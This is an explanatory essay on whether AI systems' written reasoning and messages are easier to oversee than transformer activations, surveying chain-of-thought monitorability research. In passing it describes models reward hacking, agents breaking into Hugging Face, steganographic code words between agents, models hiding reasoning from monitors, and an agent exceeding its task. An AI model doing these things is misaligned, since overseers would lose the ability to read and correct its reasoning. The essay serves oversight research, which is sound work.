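# Is natural language easier to interpret than a transformer's internal activations?

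## The claim, the objection and the terms they use

A large language model takes in text and produces text. In between, it computes with activations, which are long lists of numbers. People who want to check what the model is doing can examine either the text or the activations. One approach in AI safety is to build systems that reason and communicate in ordinary language, so that people can follow the reasoning and intervene. The main objection is that a model may not use words as people do, so text that looks clear could mislead its reader.

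In a short March 2023 post on LessWrong, a discussion forum with a strong interest in AI risk, Peter Hroššo argued that natural language is "more interpretable than the inner processes of large transformers". The transformer is the network design behind nearly all leading language models. Hroššo wrote that language models were already huge and opaque, and that the methods for looking inside them were not good enough. Hroššo thought the models of the day probably ran no dangerous hidden processes, but larger ones might. In what was openly a rough sketch, Hroššo proposed banning models bigger than the biggest that existed and instead building specialist models of roughly human ability that would cooperate by sending each other text. Together they might become superhuman, but people could still read the messages and intervene.

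A commenter replied that the claim had some merit but implicitly assumed that the transformer uses natural language the way a human does. The commenter linked to earlier posts on externalised reasoning oversight (making a model reason in text and checking that text for reasoning we disapprove of) and steganography (hiding one message inside another that looks innocent).

Hroššo answered first that a hidden message has to be small relative to the visible one that carries it, so text can carry little secret information compared with what flows inside a large model. Second, understanding the first level of a message, even if there is another beneath it, is a big improvement on understanding almost nothing of the weights and activations. Hroššo granted that the proposal did not deal with deception or side channels, but thought specialisation would help, because a model trained on computer science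 might invent a secret code and then have trouble teaching it to a model that knows only biology.

Neither answer shows that the assumption is true. They support the weaker claim that text is still the better bet if the assumption is partly false. That claim is easier to defend, but it has weaknesses. A small secret can be enough if the receiving model only needs a signal to begin, and it would take experiments to find out how much gets through. Understanding part of a message is better than understanding none of it only if that part isn't misleading about the rest. The claim also depends heavily on how capable the specialists are, since messages don't reveal what a specialist works out alone. Other commenters worried that a cap on size could make each model's internals harder to interpret, because a smaller network has to pack more concepts into the same numbers.

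### From a sentence to the next token

The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025) uses the fragment "The chicken didn't cross the road because it" to explain the transformer. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. We will assume it gets eight here, one per word. It then looks up each token in a table to get a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token (512 numbers in the original 2017 transformer), and adds information about the token's position. At this stage, the vector for "it" contains no information about chickens.

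The vectors then pass upward through a stack of layers, or blocks, anywhere from 12 to 96 of them or more. Each block mixes information between positions, by a mechanism called attention, and then processes each position separately with a small network of its own. In simplified form, the attention output at position i is a weighted sum of the vectors up to and including that position:

aᵢ = αᵢ₁x₁ + αᵢ₂x₂ + … + αᵢᵢxᵢ

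Here xⱼ is the vector at position j, and αᵢⱼ is its weight in the sum. To get the weights, the model takes the dot product of xᵢ with each xⱼ, which tends to be large when the two vectors are similar, and rescales the results so that they are positive and add up to 1. A real transformer first multiplies each vector by learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It computes the weights from the dot products of queries with keys, then uses them to sum the values. It also runs several of these attention operations in parallel.

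For "it", attention gives large weights to "chicken" and "road", since the pronoun could still refer to either. The block adds the result to the vector already at "it", which then contains information from both nouns. The next block takes this updated vector as its input.

These vectors, at every layer and position, are the activations. The weights are the matrices that determine them. The weights stay the same after training, while the activations are new for each text. After the last layer, another matrix turns the last position's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The model samples one, perhaps "was", adds it to the text and runs again. After "was" and "too", it might sample "tired" or "wide". A reader can't tell which noun the pronoun stood for until that word appears, but the activations had represented both possibilities three words earlier.

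Even in this toy case, eight tokens produce 49,152 numbers, counting one vector of 512 numbers per token in each of the 12 blocks, while the output is one word. Training, rather than a person, determined what those numbers stand for. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), which describes a tool the AI company built for reading activations in its Claude models, compares activations to neural activity in a brain, which also encodes thoughts that nobody can easily decode.

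### Chains of thought and messages

A chain of thought is text that a model writes as working before it answers or acts. Each token the model writes becomes input to its first layer, so the text can affect what the model computes next. Inside the network, information moves only up through the layers and across to later positions, so a result from a late layer can reach an early layer only through a written token. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a joint paper by researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations, describes the chain of thought as a form of working memory.

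Developers now train "reasoning models" to write such text at length. In its basic form, this training scores only the final answer, so the working may contain things the model has learned to keep out of its answers, such as an intention to cheat. Developers therefore run automated monitors over the working. No such monitor was running on OpenAI's agents when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in 2026. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, report OpenAI's view that its monitoring system would probably have caught the activity.

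A message is text that one model, or one call to a model, passes to another. It is a tighter bottleneck than a chain of thought because a separate model that receives it gets only the tokens and has to compute its own activations from them. When a model writes a chain of thought, attention lets each new position draw on the activations at all earlier positions, so part of the reasoning can happen in the activations without appearing in the text.

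A message has to make sense to its recipient, while a chain of thought only has to work for its writer. Words with private meanings are therefore no use in a message unless the recipient shares those meanings, as two copies of the same model might. Hroššo was writing about messages, but much of the evidence since then concerns chains of thought, so results for one should be applied to the other with care.

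### Legible, complete, faithful, monitorable

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59. Two computations ran in parallel. One estimated the sum at about 92, the other determined that the last digit was 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the method taught in school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. Anthropic suggests that the model learned to explain arithmetic by imitating explanations people had written, but had to learn to do arithmetic in its activations without those explanations to guide it.

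A text is legible if a human reader can follow it, and the account of the sum is perfectly legible. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) grades legibility from 0, for gibberish or text in the wrong language, to 4, for text that is in the language of the prompt and easy to follow throughout. The grade does not depend on the quality of the reasoning.

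Coverage is whether the text contains all the reasoning needed to reach the answer. Emmons and colleagues grade it on the same scale, by asking whether someone with the user's expertise could reach the same output without supplying any non-trivial step. The account of the sum would again score 4, the top mark. If the model had written it in Base64, a code that turns text into strings of letters and digits, its legibility score would drop sharply but its coverage score would not change, because decoding recovers every step.

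The account is not faithful, meaning that it does not accurately report the process that produced the answer. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (2020) contrasts faithfulness with plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, and gives the example of a judge who sees a program's prediction about whether someone will reoffend. The worst case may be that the judge believes an explanation that does not match the program's reasoning. This matters for Hroššo's second answer because, unlike the judge, a reader who understood nothing would know it.

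Faithfulness is also the hardest of these properties to measure. Emmons and colleagues chose legibility and coverage partly because nobody can yet interpret a model's internal computation well enough to check a text against it. Researchers use substitute measures of faithfulness. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these rest on different assumptions and can lead to different conclusions across tasks and models. Anthropic could compare the model's words about 36 + 59 with a traced computation, but researchers seldom have such a trace for a chain of thought thousands of words long.

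It is also unclear how much a text should explain. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) point out in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* that a text describing every influence on an answer would be a transcript of the entire computation. They ask instead for an abstraction that names the key factors, but concede that "key" is not well defined.

Monitorability is how well a monitor that reads the text can predict a given property of the model's behaviour. It doesn't require the text to be a true report, and it depends heavily on which property is being predicted. Bürger and colleagues, following earlier work, distinguish properties of the outcome (did the model cheat on a coding task?), of the process (which steps did it take?) and of the influences on it (why this answer?). The account of 36 + 59 is a good guide to the outcome but not to the process. Someone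 who used it to predict the model's mistakes on other sums would expect forgotten carries, but would probably find different errors.

An incomplete text can still be useful in this sense. Korbak and colleagues mention models that wrote "Let's hack" in their reasoning before misbehaving, which is nearly all the evidence a monitor needs.

The addition example is unrepresentative in one respect. The model gave its answer before the explanation, so the explanation cannot have helped produce the answer. A chain of thought comes before the answer and may help produce it. For that reason, Emmons and colleagues score only correct responses to tasks hard enough that a model should need to write its reasoning down. On such tasks, five models from 2025, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, averaged above 95% of full marks for both legibility (whether a person can follow the text) and coverage (whether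 the text leads to the answer), as graded by another language model. These scores do not measure whether the model reached the answer by the same route, which Emmons and colleagues treat as a separate question.

### The argument as numbered premises

Hroššo's remark, and the case for monitoring chains of thought that resembles it, needs four things to be true:

1. Models pass what matters through text.
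2. The text means to them roughly what it means to us.
3. What they write is connected to what they do.
4. Activations are harder to read than the text.

If all four hold, a system that has to reason and communicate in text is easier to oversee than one that keeps its reasoning in activations.

Davies and Bearman break down chain-of-thought monitoring in a similar way. In their account, the text must exist and be necessary for complex reasoning, it must be faithful and in readable human language, the monitor must catch harmful behaviour, and reading the text must add something to watching the model's actions. They compare reading the text with watching actions, whereas Hroššo compared it with reading activations, so a chain of thought could pass their test and still be a worse source than a good tool for reading the network. They also order the conditions so that if an early one fails, the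 later ones no longer matter. The four premises above depend less on one another, and each can fail alone.

The commenter objects to premise 2. A high legibility score doesn't rule out the objection, because a text can be easy to follow and still mean something else to the model. Korbak and colleagues accept that a system could in principle use tokens with "completely different meanings" that nobody could decode, and that most monitoring would then fail. They doubt that current models do this, because the first stage of training, in which a model learns from text, gives it a strong tendency to use language much as people do. That is a reason to expect premise 2 to hold after the first stage, but a weaker reason to expect it to hold after later training.

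Some drift is visible. Davies and Bearman describe an OpenAI report on misaligned agents, which included "plain-language interpretations" alongside the agents' own chains of thought, presumably because readers would have struggled with the originals. The objection is hard to test when the text is still fluent English but its meaning has shifted, because readers would see no sign of the change.

Premise 1 can fail even if everything the model writes is plain and true, because the model may do less of its reasoning in words. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it disclosed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability" compared with earlier models. It also disclosed that the model can complete a much larger set of tasks with no chain of thought. Press reports attributed this to a "looped" design that lets the model do more reasoning before it has to write anything,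 which OpenAI has not categorically confirmed. Google DeepMind also called its Gemini 4 Argon more challenging to monitor than past models, though it found the reasoning still legible and informative. Davies and Bearman, who collect these disclosures, add that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was less faithful in some scenarios than that of a previous-generation model, so premise 3 may also have weakened in that case.

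Bürger and colleagues tested whether premise 3 automatically holds on hard problems, where the model cannot reach the answer without writing. They used four models from the openly available Qwen and Gemma families and compared how often each model gives a certain answer with and without a particular fact in the prompt. If a model makes the right diagnosis 60% of the time with a fact about the patient and 45% of the time without it, then at least 15 of every 60 correct diagnoses, a quarter, depend at least partly on that fact. A monitorable chain of thought should mention the fact's influence in at least a quarter of the correct diagnoses.

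To rule out explanations invented after the fact, they also looked at cases in which the model had less than a 1% chance of giving the answer without a chain of thought. On a difficult medical task, the patient's sex influenced at least 19% of the correct responses in these cases and a clinical attribute influenced at least 24%, but these influences were almost never stated in the chains of thought.

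Bürger and colleagues explain that a model may have to write out its conversion of laboratory values into familiar units, but may then take the patient's age into account in a single unwritten step. The model needs the written reasoning to reach the diagnosis, but not to be influenced by age, which is what the monitor is looking for. A bias evidently need not involve many consecutive steps of reasoning. They expect monitoring to work better for behaviour that does, as an elaborate plan to deceive might.

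Premise 4 is a comparison that depends on how good the tools for interpreting activations are. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers needed a few hours to understand a model's computation on a prompt of a few dozen words, and even then their method captured only a fraction of it. The tool that the company described in May 2026 turns an activation into sentences that anyone can read, though the sentences are sometimes wrong. If such tools became reliable and took little effort to use, there would be less reason to make a system use text, even if premises 1 to 3 remained true and text stayed as readable as it is now.

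## Why text should be easier to read than activations

In August 2022 Tamera Lanham, who later worked on the idea at Anthropic, proposed externalised reasoning oversight, which means having language models think out loud so that people can check their reasoning. Researchers had recently found that models did better on logical problems when prompted to work step by step. Such methods had reached 50.3% on MATH, a set of competition problems, which was the best result at the time. Lanham argued that if the written steps help produce the answer, an overseer can check them for reasoning that people would disapprove of, such as a plan to deceive or gain power, before the model acts.

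For the proposal to work, researchers would need tests of whether written reasoning is authentic, models that pass those tests, and ways to oversee the reasoning once they could trust it. Lanham admitted that "authentic" was vague, but she meant whatever would let us trust that reasoning we disapprove of couldn't go undetected. Fabien Roger, another alignment researcher, later summarised authentic reasoning as complete, straightforward and causally responsible for the output. Complete reasoning includes every step that a person would consider important, and straightforward reasoning has no crucial information hidden in it. If a model answers "A" and only then explains why, the explanation isn't causally responsible for the answer.

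Text is easier to edit than activations, which makes it easier to test whether a model is using it. Suppose a model is working out when a train arrives and writes that the journey takes three hours. A researcher can change "three" to "four", let the model continue and see whether the arrival time moves by an hour. If it does, the model was using that line. If it doesn't, the model may have ignored the line, or it may have noticed the mistake and corrected it without saying so. Lanham drafted some tests of her own and thought that even all of them together were far from foolproof. Researchers can edit activations too, but to make the same change they first have to find out which of many thousands of numbers represent the length of the journey.

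To get models that pass, Lanham suggested building them with fewer layers, which would leave less room for internal reasoning and make them depend more on what they write. She also suggested training a model against an adversary that tries to read the answer from the activations while the model is still writing its steps. An automated checker, perhaps much simpler than the model, could scan the reasoning and block an action. Developers could also train the model on people's approval of its reasoning, though she warned that this might teach it to disguise the reasoning.

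One commenter doubted that the first condition made the problem any easier. To confirm that a text reports everything a model is thinking, researchers would have to know what the model is thinking, and finding that out would already solve much of interpretability. Another pointed out that many decisions are easier to make than to justify, so a model that has to explain itself may lose to one that doesn't. Another worry was that an AI could do enormous harm as a side effect of a large project without thinking about people at all, much as humans have wiped out species by changing their surroundings, so its reasoning would contain nothing objectionable. Lanham replied that she was only trying to catch reasoning we would disapprove of, and that other dangers would remain.

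The doubt about the first condition is hard to answer directly, so later versions of the argument mostly avoid it and focus on what a system could not do without putting it into text.

### Goals and plans in sentences

In 2023 Paul Colognese considered systems like AutoGPT, a program that strings together many calls to a language model, saves the results in memory and passes them to other tools. Colognese assumed that no single call could successfully pursue a goal in the world by itself. If so, the danger would come from the whole system. Its parts have to pass information to one another, and an overseer can read that information.

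Oversight of this kind fails if information about the goal never enters the messages, or if it enters them in a form the overseer can't recognise. Colognese thought the first unlikely, because a system has to act, observe the result and adjust to achieve something in the world, so later calls need to know the goal. The second could happen because shorter, more cryptic messages are more efficient, especially if developers train the whole system for results. It could also happen because one call is trying to deceive. But Colognese noted that a deceptive call would have an alignment problem of its own, since it would have to write a prompt that makes the next call deceptive too, with the same aim, without arousing suspicion.

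The philosophers Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini, in *Language Agents Reduce the Risk of Existential Catastrophe*, make a stronger claim for such systems. Their language agents keep beliefs, goals, plans and observations as lists of English sentences, and a program gives the language model instructions for using each list. Their main example is Smallville, a simulated town built by Park and colleagues in 2023. Each resident has a written backstory and a running record of what it has seen. The language model picks out the important memories, draws general conclusions from them and writes a plan for the day. One resident, Sam Moore, wakes up with the goal of running in a local election and spends the day asking neighbours for their votes. Anyone who wants to know why he does this can read the goal in his file.

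Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini concede that the network that writes the plan is as opaque as ever. They compare it to a person's neurons, since we also understand people through their beliefs and desires rather than their neurons. Individual neurons, biological or artificial, are poor guides to thought. A single artificial neuron may respond to both dogs and cars, because the network can save space by using one neuron for two things that rarely appear together.

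They also consider a language model that secretly has its own goals. Its weights don't change while the agent runs, so the model could follow a long-term plan only by storing it in the agent's memory, where the plan "would not be secret". They add that the model would have little reason to mislead anyone, since nobody tells it that its outputs steer an agent.

That last point is weaker now that developers train models specifically to reason before taking actions. The argument about memory remains more convincing, but it covers only plans that the system has to remember. A fixed preference in the weights, say for one supplier over another, can influence every call in the same way without appearing in the stored text. The argument also depends on the stored sentences meaning what they appear to mean. Goldstein's answer to that worry relies on a translation function, a rule for working out what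 a text means to the system from its wording.

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini also quantify the benefit. They start from an earlier estimate of about a 10% chance that, if advanced AI arrives, humans catastrophically lose control of it. The estimate falls to 1.9% or 0.05%, depending on how much language agents reduce three of the four probabilities behind it. They chose the sizes of these reductions for illustration, so the results show how much the risk would fall if the argument were right, but aren't evidence that it is right.

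### The route back to the first layer

Colognese and the two philosophers rely on the program around the model to force information into text. The transformer itself also does some of this. Write h(l, t) for the activation at layer l and position t. Then

h(l, t) = f( h(l−1, 1), h(l−1, 2), …, h(l−1, t) )

where f stands for the attention and processing that layer l performs. Each activation depends on the layer below it, at its own position and all earlier ones. The lowest, h(0, t), is the vector for token t.

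Suppose a four-layer model is solving a problem, and its third layer computes a subtotal of 57 at position 10. At every later position, the fourth layer can use this result through attention, but the first three layers can't, because they read only from layers below the third. The model can therefore do one more step of the problem in its activations, but it doesn't have enough layers left to do five. If it writes "57", the number enters the first layer as a new token, and all four layers can work on it.

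Extra positions let the model do more work in parallel, but they don't lengthen the longest chain of hidden steps, which can't exceed the number of layers. Each token the model writes lets the chain begin again. Roger estimated that even if only one token in ten is useful, writing 4,000 tokens gives a model about 400 times as many consecutive steps as it has without writing.

Information from a transformer's late layers can return to its early layers only as human-readable tokens. The written token is therefore a text bottleneck, but only on this route. When separate models share no activations, all information between them passes as text.

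Researchers at Google DeepMind have turned the length of the hidden chain into a measure called opaque serial depth. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth*, from a nonprofit that works on AI safety, gives a version that companies could report. It counts the longest chain of elementary operations, each combining two numbers into one, that doesn't pass through text. For a standard transformer this comes to roughly

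layers × (4 × log₂(size of an activation) + log₂(length of the text) + 17)

with each logarithm rounded up. The logarithms appear because a computer can add up 8,000 numbers in 13 rounds by working in pairs. With 80 layers, activations of 8,000 numbers and a text of 100,000 tokens, the depth is 80 × (52 + 17 + 17), or 6,880. Doubling the length of the text adds only 80. According to Redwood Research, no openly available model that reasons in text exceeds 17,000.

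Some designs remove the limit. A looped transformer sends its activations through the same layers several times before it writes anything, so two loops double the depth. In one form of latent communication, a model feeds its activations back to itself instead of tokens, and the depth grows in proportion to the number of steps. With 1,000 such steps, the 80-layer model's depth would rise from 6,880 to almost seven million. Agents also add depth when they pass activations to each other, though not when they send text, however many agents there are.

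The measure counts text as readable by definition. Redwood Research requires that the model first learned its tokens from human-readable material and that nobody then redesigned the model to use those tokens as a code for something else. Ordinary training for results is allowed, even if it makes the text illegible in practice. A low depth therefore shows that the model can't do much between one piece of text and the next, but not whether anyone can understand the text.

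### Seventeen bits and 128,000

The bottleneck is also narrow. A token chosen from a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most log₂ 100,000, or about 17 bits. An activation at a single layer and position, with 8,000 numbers of 16 bits each, can hold 128,000 bits. It would take more than 7,500 tokens to match that capacity.

Fluent text carries far less information than the same number of tokens could, because most words are fairly predictable. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A model with a perplexity of 8 is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among eight equally likely options, which is three bits. A secret hidden in natural-looking text can use only those bits, so at that perplexity a message of 1,000 tokens could hide at most about 3,000 bits, or some 375 characters at eight bits each. That supports Hroššo's point that text can't carry much in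 secret, but 375 characters is plenty for a password and an instruction.

The 128,000 bits are also only an upper limit on how much information the activations can hold. In a standard transformer, the text so far and the weights completely determine the activations, so the activations contain no facts that aren't already in the text or the weights. They do contain results of computation, such as a conclusion that the model has drawn from the text but not yet written down. An overseer wants to know these results, which would be just as important if they took up only a few bits.

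The size of a channel doesn't determine whether people can understand what it carries. Seventeen bits are enough to pick out one entry from a list of 100,000, so a single word can carry a hidden instruction if two agents have agreed, for example, that "Tuesday" means "start deleting the files". A long novel contains millions of bits and is easy to read. We can read text because people already share a language, and language models learned theirs from what people wrote. A narrow channel does help an overseer by limiting how much there is to check. A text of 1,000 tokens is two or three pages long, while an 80-layer model that computes one activation of 8,000 numbers per layer and position produces 640 million numbers in reading it.

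### Thoughts that have to pass through English

Roger combined these ideas in 2023 into what he called the Translucent Thoughts hypotheses:

1. The first AI systems able to automate all cognitive tasks will have large language models at their core.
2. A language model can't find an effective plan to defeat humanity in a single forward pass, which is one trip through its layers.
3. Language models will solve complex tasks by writing English text, whether as notes to themselves or as messages to other models.

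Roger gave the hypotheses around a 20% chance of being true together if such systems arrive before 2030.

Roger based the second claim on two estimates, that such a plan would take more than 2,000 consecutive steps and that models with more than 2,000 layers would be too expensive before 2030. People need minutes to think up a complex deception, and a neuron takes about a millisecond to fire, which allows for more than 100,000 steps. Roger listed several ways the argument could be wrong, for example that a network might use its steps more efficiently than a brain does, or that a system extremely good at hacking might not need much of a plan.

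For the third, Roger had to explain why developers wouldn't replace text with something that has more capacity. One reason was that sampling a token selects a single line of reasoning and discards the noise. Another was that a model already knows how to reason in the language it was trained on, but would have to develop a richer, private code from scratch, with very little reward along the way. Roger thought this argument would fail if reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results, proved more powerful than expected.

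Roger required less of a model than Lanham did. On extremely hard tasks, the model had to write down at least some of the relevant steps, but the text could be incomplete and some lines could have no effect on the answer. Such a model could often explain its easy decisions badly and still be unable to plan a takeover without writing down some of the plan. Roger called these thoughts "translucent" because the English might also contain information that people can't see, and didn't consider such systems safe by default.

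Two years later Korbak and colleagues gave the argument its best-known form, which distinguishes necessity from propensity. A model can't succeed at hard enough tasks without writing its reasoning down, and it may tend to write it down on easier tasks too. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety*, a talk on the paper, Korbak (2025) calls necessity the theoretical argument and propensity the empirical one. Korbak also thinks critics have overstated how unfaithful chains of thought are, because they often test models on tasks that don't require one, where the written reasoning can be for show.

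Necessity is the stronger of the two reasons, since a model can't add layers to itself. But it guarantees only that some of the reasoning appears in the text. Korbak and colleagues accept that the visible part could look harmless while the incriminating part stays in the activations. They also call it an open question whether the most serious harms require difficult reasoning, though they think many probably do, such as a model secretly copying itself out of a company's computers.

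### What models can do without writing

*How hard is hard enough* is something that researchers can measure, by comparing a model's accuracy with and without written steps. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026) describes a direct test of the idea that a transformer's limited depth is what makes writing necessary. It predicts large gains on mathematics, where each step depends on the last, and losses on questions that need little more than recall. The results for one model, Qwen-7B, and the average gain across all three models in the study were:

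| Test | Without written steps | With written steps | Average gain, three models |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (school word problems) | 23.1% | 91.1% | 60.6 points |
| MATH (competition problems) | 16.8% | 84.3% | 60.5 points |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 74.1% | 78.7% | 3.2 points |
| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 90.5% | 90.5% | 1.4 points |
| HumanEval (short programs) | 74.4% | 45.7% | 1.2 points |

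The first prediction held for all three models, but the second didn't, since writing made almost no difference on the exam and science questions. The small average gain in programming combines a loss of 28.7 points for Qwen-7B with gains of 9.1 and 23.2 for the other two. The exam questions matter as much for oversight as the mathematics, because a model can answer most of them without visible reasoning. If it does write some, that text may have played no part in the answer.

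*Spontaneous reasoning reorders language models' gains from chain-of-thought* (2026) reports a larger comparison, covering 29 models. Median accuracy on GSM8K was 25.9% when the models had to answer immediately and 91.9% when they could write their steps. On 500 problems from MATH, the medians were 22.3% and 77.2%. The gap shrinks as models grow. Three Mistral models all scored between 93% and 97% on GSM8K with written steps. When they had to answer immediately, the smallest scored 23.9%, the next 29.1%, and the largest 55.5%, so the largest could do more than half of these problems in its activations.

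Stronger models can do the same with some harder problems. *Capable yet Parsimonious* (2026) includes results for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on problems from HMMT, a demanding mathematics tournament for school students. The model solved 39.4% of them with its reasoning mode off, 60.6% when also asked to work step by step in its visible answer, and 84.8% when made to write its reasoning into a scratchpad tool instead. Instructions to deliberate as much as possible raised the scratchpad score to 93.9%. A model can still write a few steps in its answer with the reasoning mode off, so 39.4% may overstate what it can do in activations alone. Writing raised the score by between 21 and 55 points, so even a strong model needs written steps for many problems of this difficulty.

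OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026), by Wang and colleagues, finds that models reason better without written steps when they have lower perplexity, meaning they predict text better, after the first stage of training. Some changes in architecture also help. Developers aim for lower perplexity in that stage, so the ability to reason without written steps grows as a by-product of ordinary progress. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (2026), by draganover, collects further evidence for the link and asks all the leading companies to publish how their models' perplexity relates to the length of the tasks those models can do without written steps.

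This doesn't contradict the argument about layers. A fixed number of layers limits how many consecutive steps a model can take, but a better-trained model may get further in the same number of steps, just as someone who knows that 12 × 12 is 144 doesn't need to multiply. Redwood Research finds that the depth of openly available models has hardly grown in recent years, so added depth can't explain much of their improvement. Models still need to write out intermediate steps for tasks they can't complete within their layers, but which tasks those are keeps changing, and nobody can calculate them from the architecture alone.

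GPT-6 Astra reportedly uses looping, or "recurrent depth" (Kahn, *Why are AI safety experts alarmed*, 2026). According to *Astra is hard to monitor*, OpenAI denies that architectural changes made the model harder to monitor and attributes the decline to greater capability. Redwood Research thinks the cause is unclear and that the public evidence is consistent with greater depth contributing significantly. If looping is mostly responsible, developers could keep models reliant on text by choosing a different design. If OpenAI is right, oversight would be harder, because no choice of architecture would stop models from needing text less as they improve.

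### Writing when they don't have to

Models often write out their reasoning even when asked not to. Researchers comparing 29 models tried both asking for an immediate answer and forcing one. Meta's Llama-3.1-70B scored 54.1% on GSM8K when asked and only 33.8% when forced, because a model that is only asked to skip the steps may write them anyway. This is good evidence that models have a propensity to reason in text, but it also means that a careless test, one that asks for an immediate answer without forcing it, would count about 20 points of written reasoning as silent reasoning.

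A stricter test is to tell a model to keep particular things out of its reasoning. In March 2026 OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at this. Larger models were somewhat better, but control fell quickly with more training after the first stage and with longer thinking. *Reasoning Models Struggle to Control Their Chains of Thought* adds that models have less control over the text when they need it to get the answer right, so the need to reason in text seems to strengthen the tendency to do so. The researchers were cautiously optimistic, but they didn't understand why control was so low and urged companies to keep measuring it.

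By November, Wang and colleagues had found that reinforcement learning, and training on text written by other models, can increase a model's control over its chain of thought. This is hard to reconcile with the March result, in which further training reduced that control, and suggests that the effect depends on how developers train the model. *Astra is hard to monitor* describes GPT-6 Astra as much better at controlling its chain of thought than the previous model. Wang and colleagues describe the abilities to reason without text and to control the chain of thought as imperfect proxies for monitorability, but they expect chains of thought to become harder to monitor as models become more intelligent.

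Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, co-wrote both that study and the 2025 paper with Korbak. Constantin (2026), in *Astra appears to think without showing its work*, reports Pachocki's warning about a race towards models that nobody can monitor. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, report that many of the properties that make models monitorable are weakening in the models the UK's AI Security Institute tests before release, some faster than the institute had anticipated in May.

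## What it means for a model to use words as people do

The objection to Hroššo was about what the words mean to the model, and knowing how much a model writes down doesn't settle it. In a 2023 post on LessWrong, Stephen Fowler made that objection more precise. Colognese had worried that a system might shorten its messages to save effort or obscure them to deceive. Fowler suggested that a model might understand some phrases differently from people even before it is under any pressure to hide or compress what it writes. He agreed that passing information as text was good for safety, but thought nobody should assume that the plain reading is correct.

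Fowler had little evidence for this. Some of it came from glitch tokens, odd strings that made certain GPT-3 models behave erratically. Fowler also thought that innocent-looking text might bring out bad behaviour a model had learned in training; for example, a prompt full of references to Renaissance Italy might make a system Machiavellian. Fowler spent a few hours looking for prompts like this that a casual reader would miss, and found none.

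In another of Fowler's examples, a user reportedly asked AutoGPT to find people advertising tax avoidance schemes, and the program then tried to contact the UK tax authority about them. A keen human assistant might have done the same, because the request didn't rule it out. English is vague even between people, so a model that takes a vague instruction in an unwelcome way may still be using the words as we do.

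### Words that can stand in for each other

Before we can ask whether a word means something different to a model, we need some idea of what meaning is for a model. Fowler offered a loose working definition in a footnote: a word's meaning is how the system processes it, and two words share a meaning if swapping one for the other doesn't change the system's behaviour.

Suppose we ask a travel-booking agent for an "inexpensive" flight, then run it again with "cheap" instead, and it books the same seat but writes a chattier confirmation. By Fowler's definition the two words have different meanings, although most people would say they differ mainly in tone. Hardly any two words would have the same meaning under this definition, because different tokens start out as different vectors, and swapping them will nearly always shift the model's probabilities for the next token a little.

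People would fail to meet this definition too, since we think differently of a colleague if we hear she is "stingy" than if we hear she is "thrifty". We can fix the definition by counting only the behaviour we care about, such as which seat the agent books. Whether two words share a meaning then depends on what we want to predict, but so does monitorability.

A bigger problem is that the test compares a system's words only with one another. An agent could sell shares whenever its notes contain "buy" or "purchase", and buy them whenever its notes contain "sell" or "offload". It would pass the test, because swapping "buy" for "purchase" wouldn't change what it does. It treats the same words as synonyms as we do, but uses them with the opposite meanings. We have to compare its words with its actions to discover that.

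Paraphrase tests can also miss a difference between what words mean to a model and what they mean to people. Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, suggest rewriting a model's reasoning in different words that mean the same to people, then checking whether the model does as well as before. If it does worse, it may have relied on something in the text that people can't see, although unfamiliar wording alone can also lower performance. The agent that reads "buy" as "sell" would pass this test because it would do exactly as well as before.

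### The negated task list

Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini claimed that the program around the language model makes a language agent's stored sentences work as beliefs and goals. When they presented their agents online, a commenter replied with a similar example, a modified version of BabyAGI, which keeps its task list in English. The modified program stores the opposite of every task it receives, and reverses each task again when it takes it off the list. If the user asks for a poem about existential risk, the list reads "Do not write a poem about existential risk", so anyone who checked it would predict that the agent won't write the poem, but it does.

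Goldstein replied that the stored sentences don't need to have their ordinary meanings. We only need to be able to work out, from each agent's architecture, a translation function that maps wording to meaning. In Smallville, the simulated town, the rule is to read each sentence as it stands. In the modified BabyAGI, the rule is to put "not" in front, so the stored plan "not write a poem" means "not not write a poem", which is a plan to write one. An overseer who has looked at the code can therefore read the list correctly from then on.

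This answer works for the example because someone wrote the odd meaning into a few lines of visible code. But a language model's use of words depends on its weights. Two models with the same layers and the same kind of attention could treat "not" in opposite ways, and we couldn't tell which was which from their design. To recover the translation function, we would have to either analyse the weights and activations, which reading the text was supposed to let us avoid, or observe what the model does after it writes particular sentences.

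Watching would expose the negated task list within a few tasks, but it works less well when the odd meaning appears only in unusual cases. Suppose an agent pays invoices and uses "approved" as people do, except that with new suppliers it also counts a request as approved when nobody has answered it. A thousand payments to old suppliers would all fit the ordinary meaning. Overseers worry most about rare behaviour, which they observe least often.

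Goldstein's reply therefore holds only in a weaker form. Some translation function exists for any system that uses its text consistently, but we can't count on finding it when the weights are learned. It matters a great deal whether the function is simple and close to ordinary English, as another commenter thought it might be.

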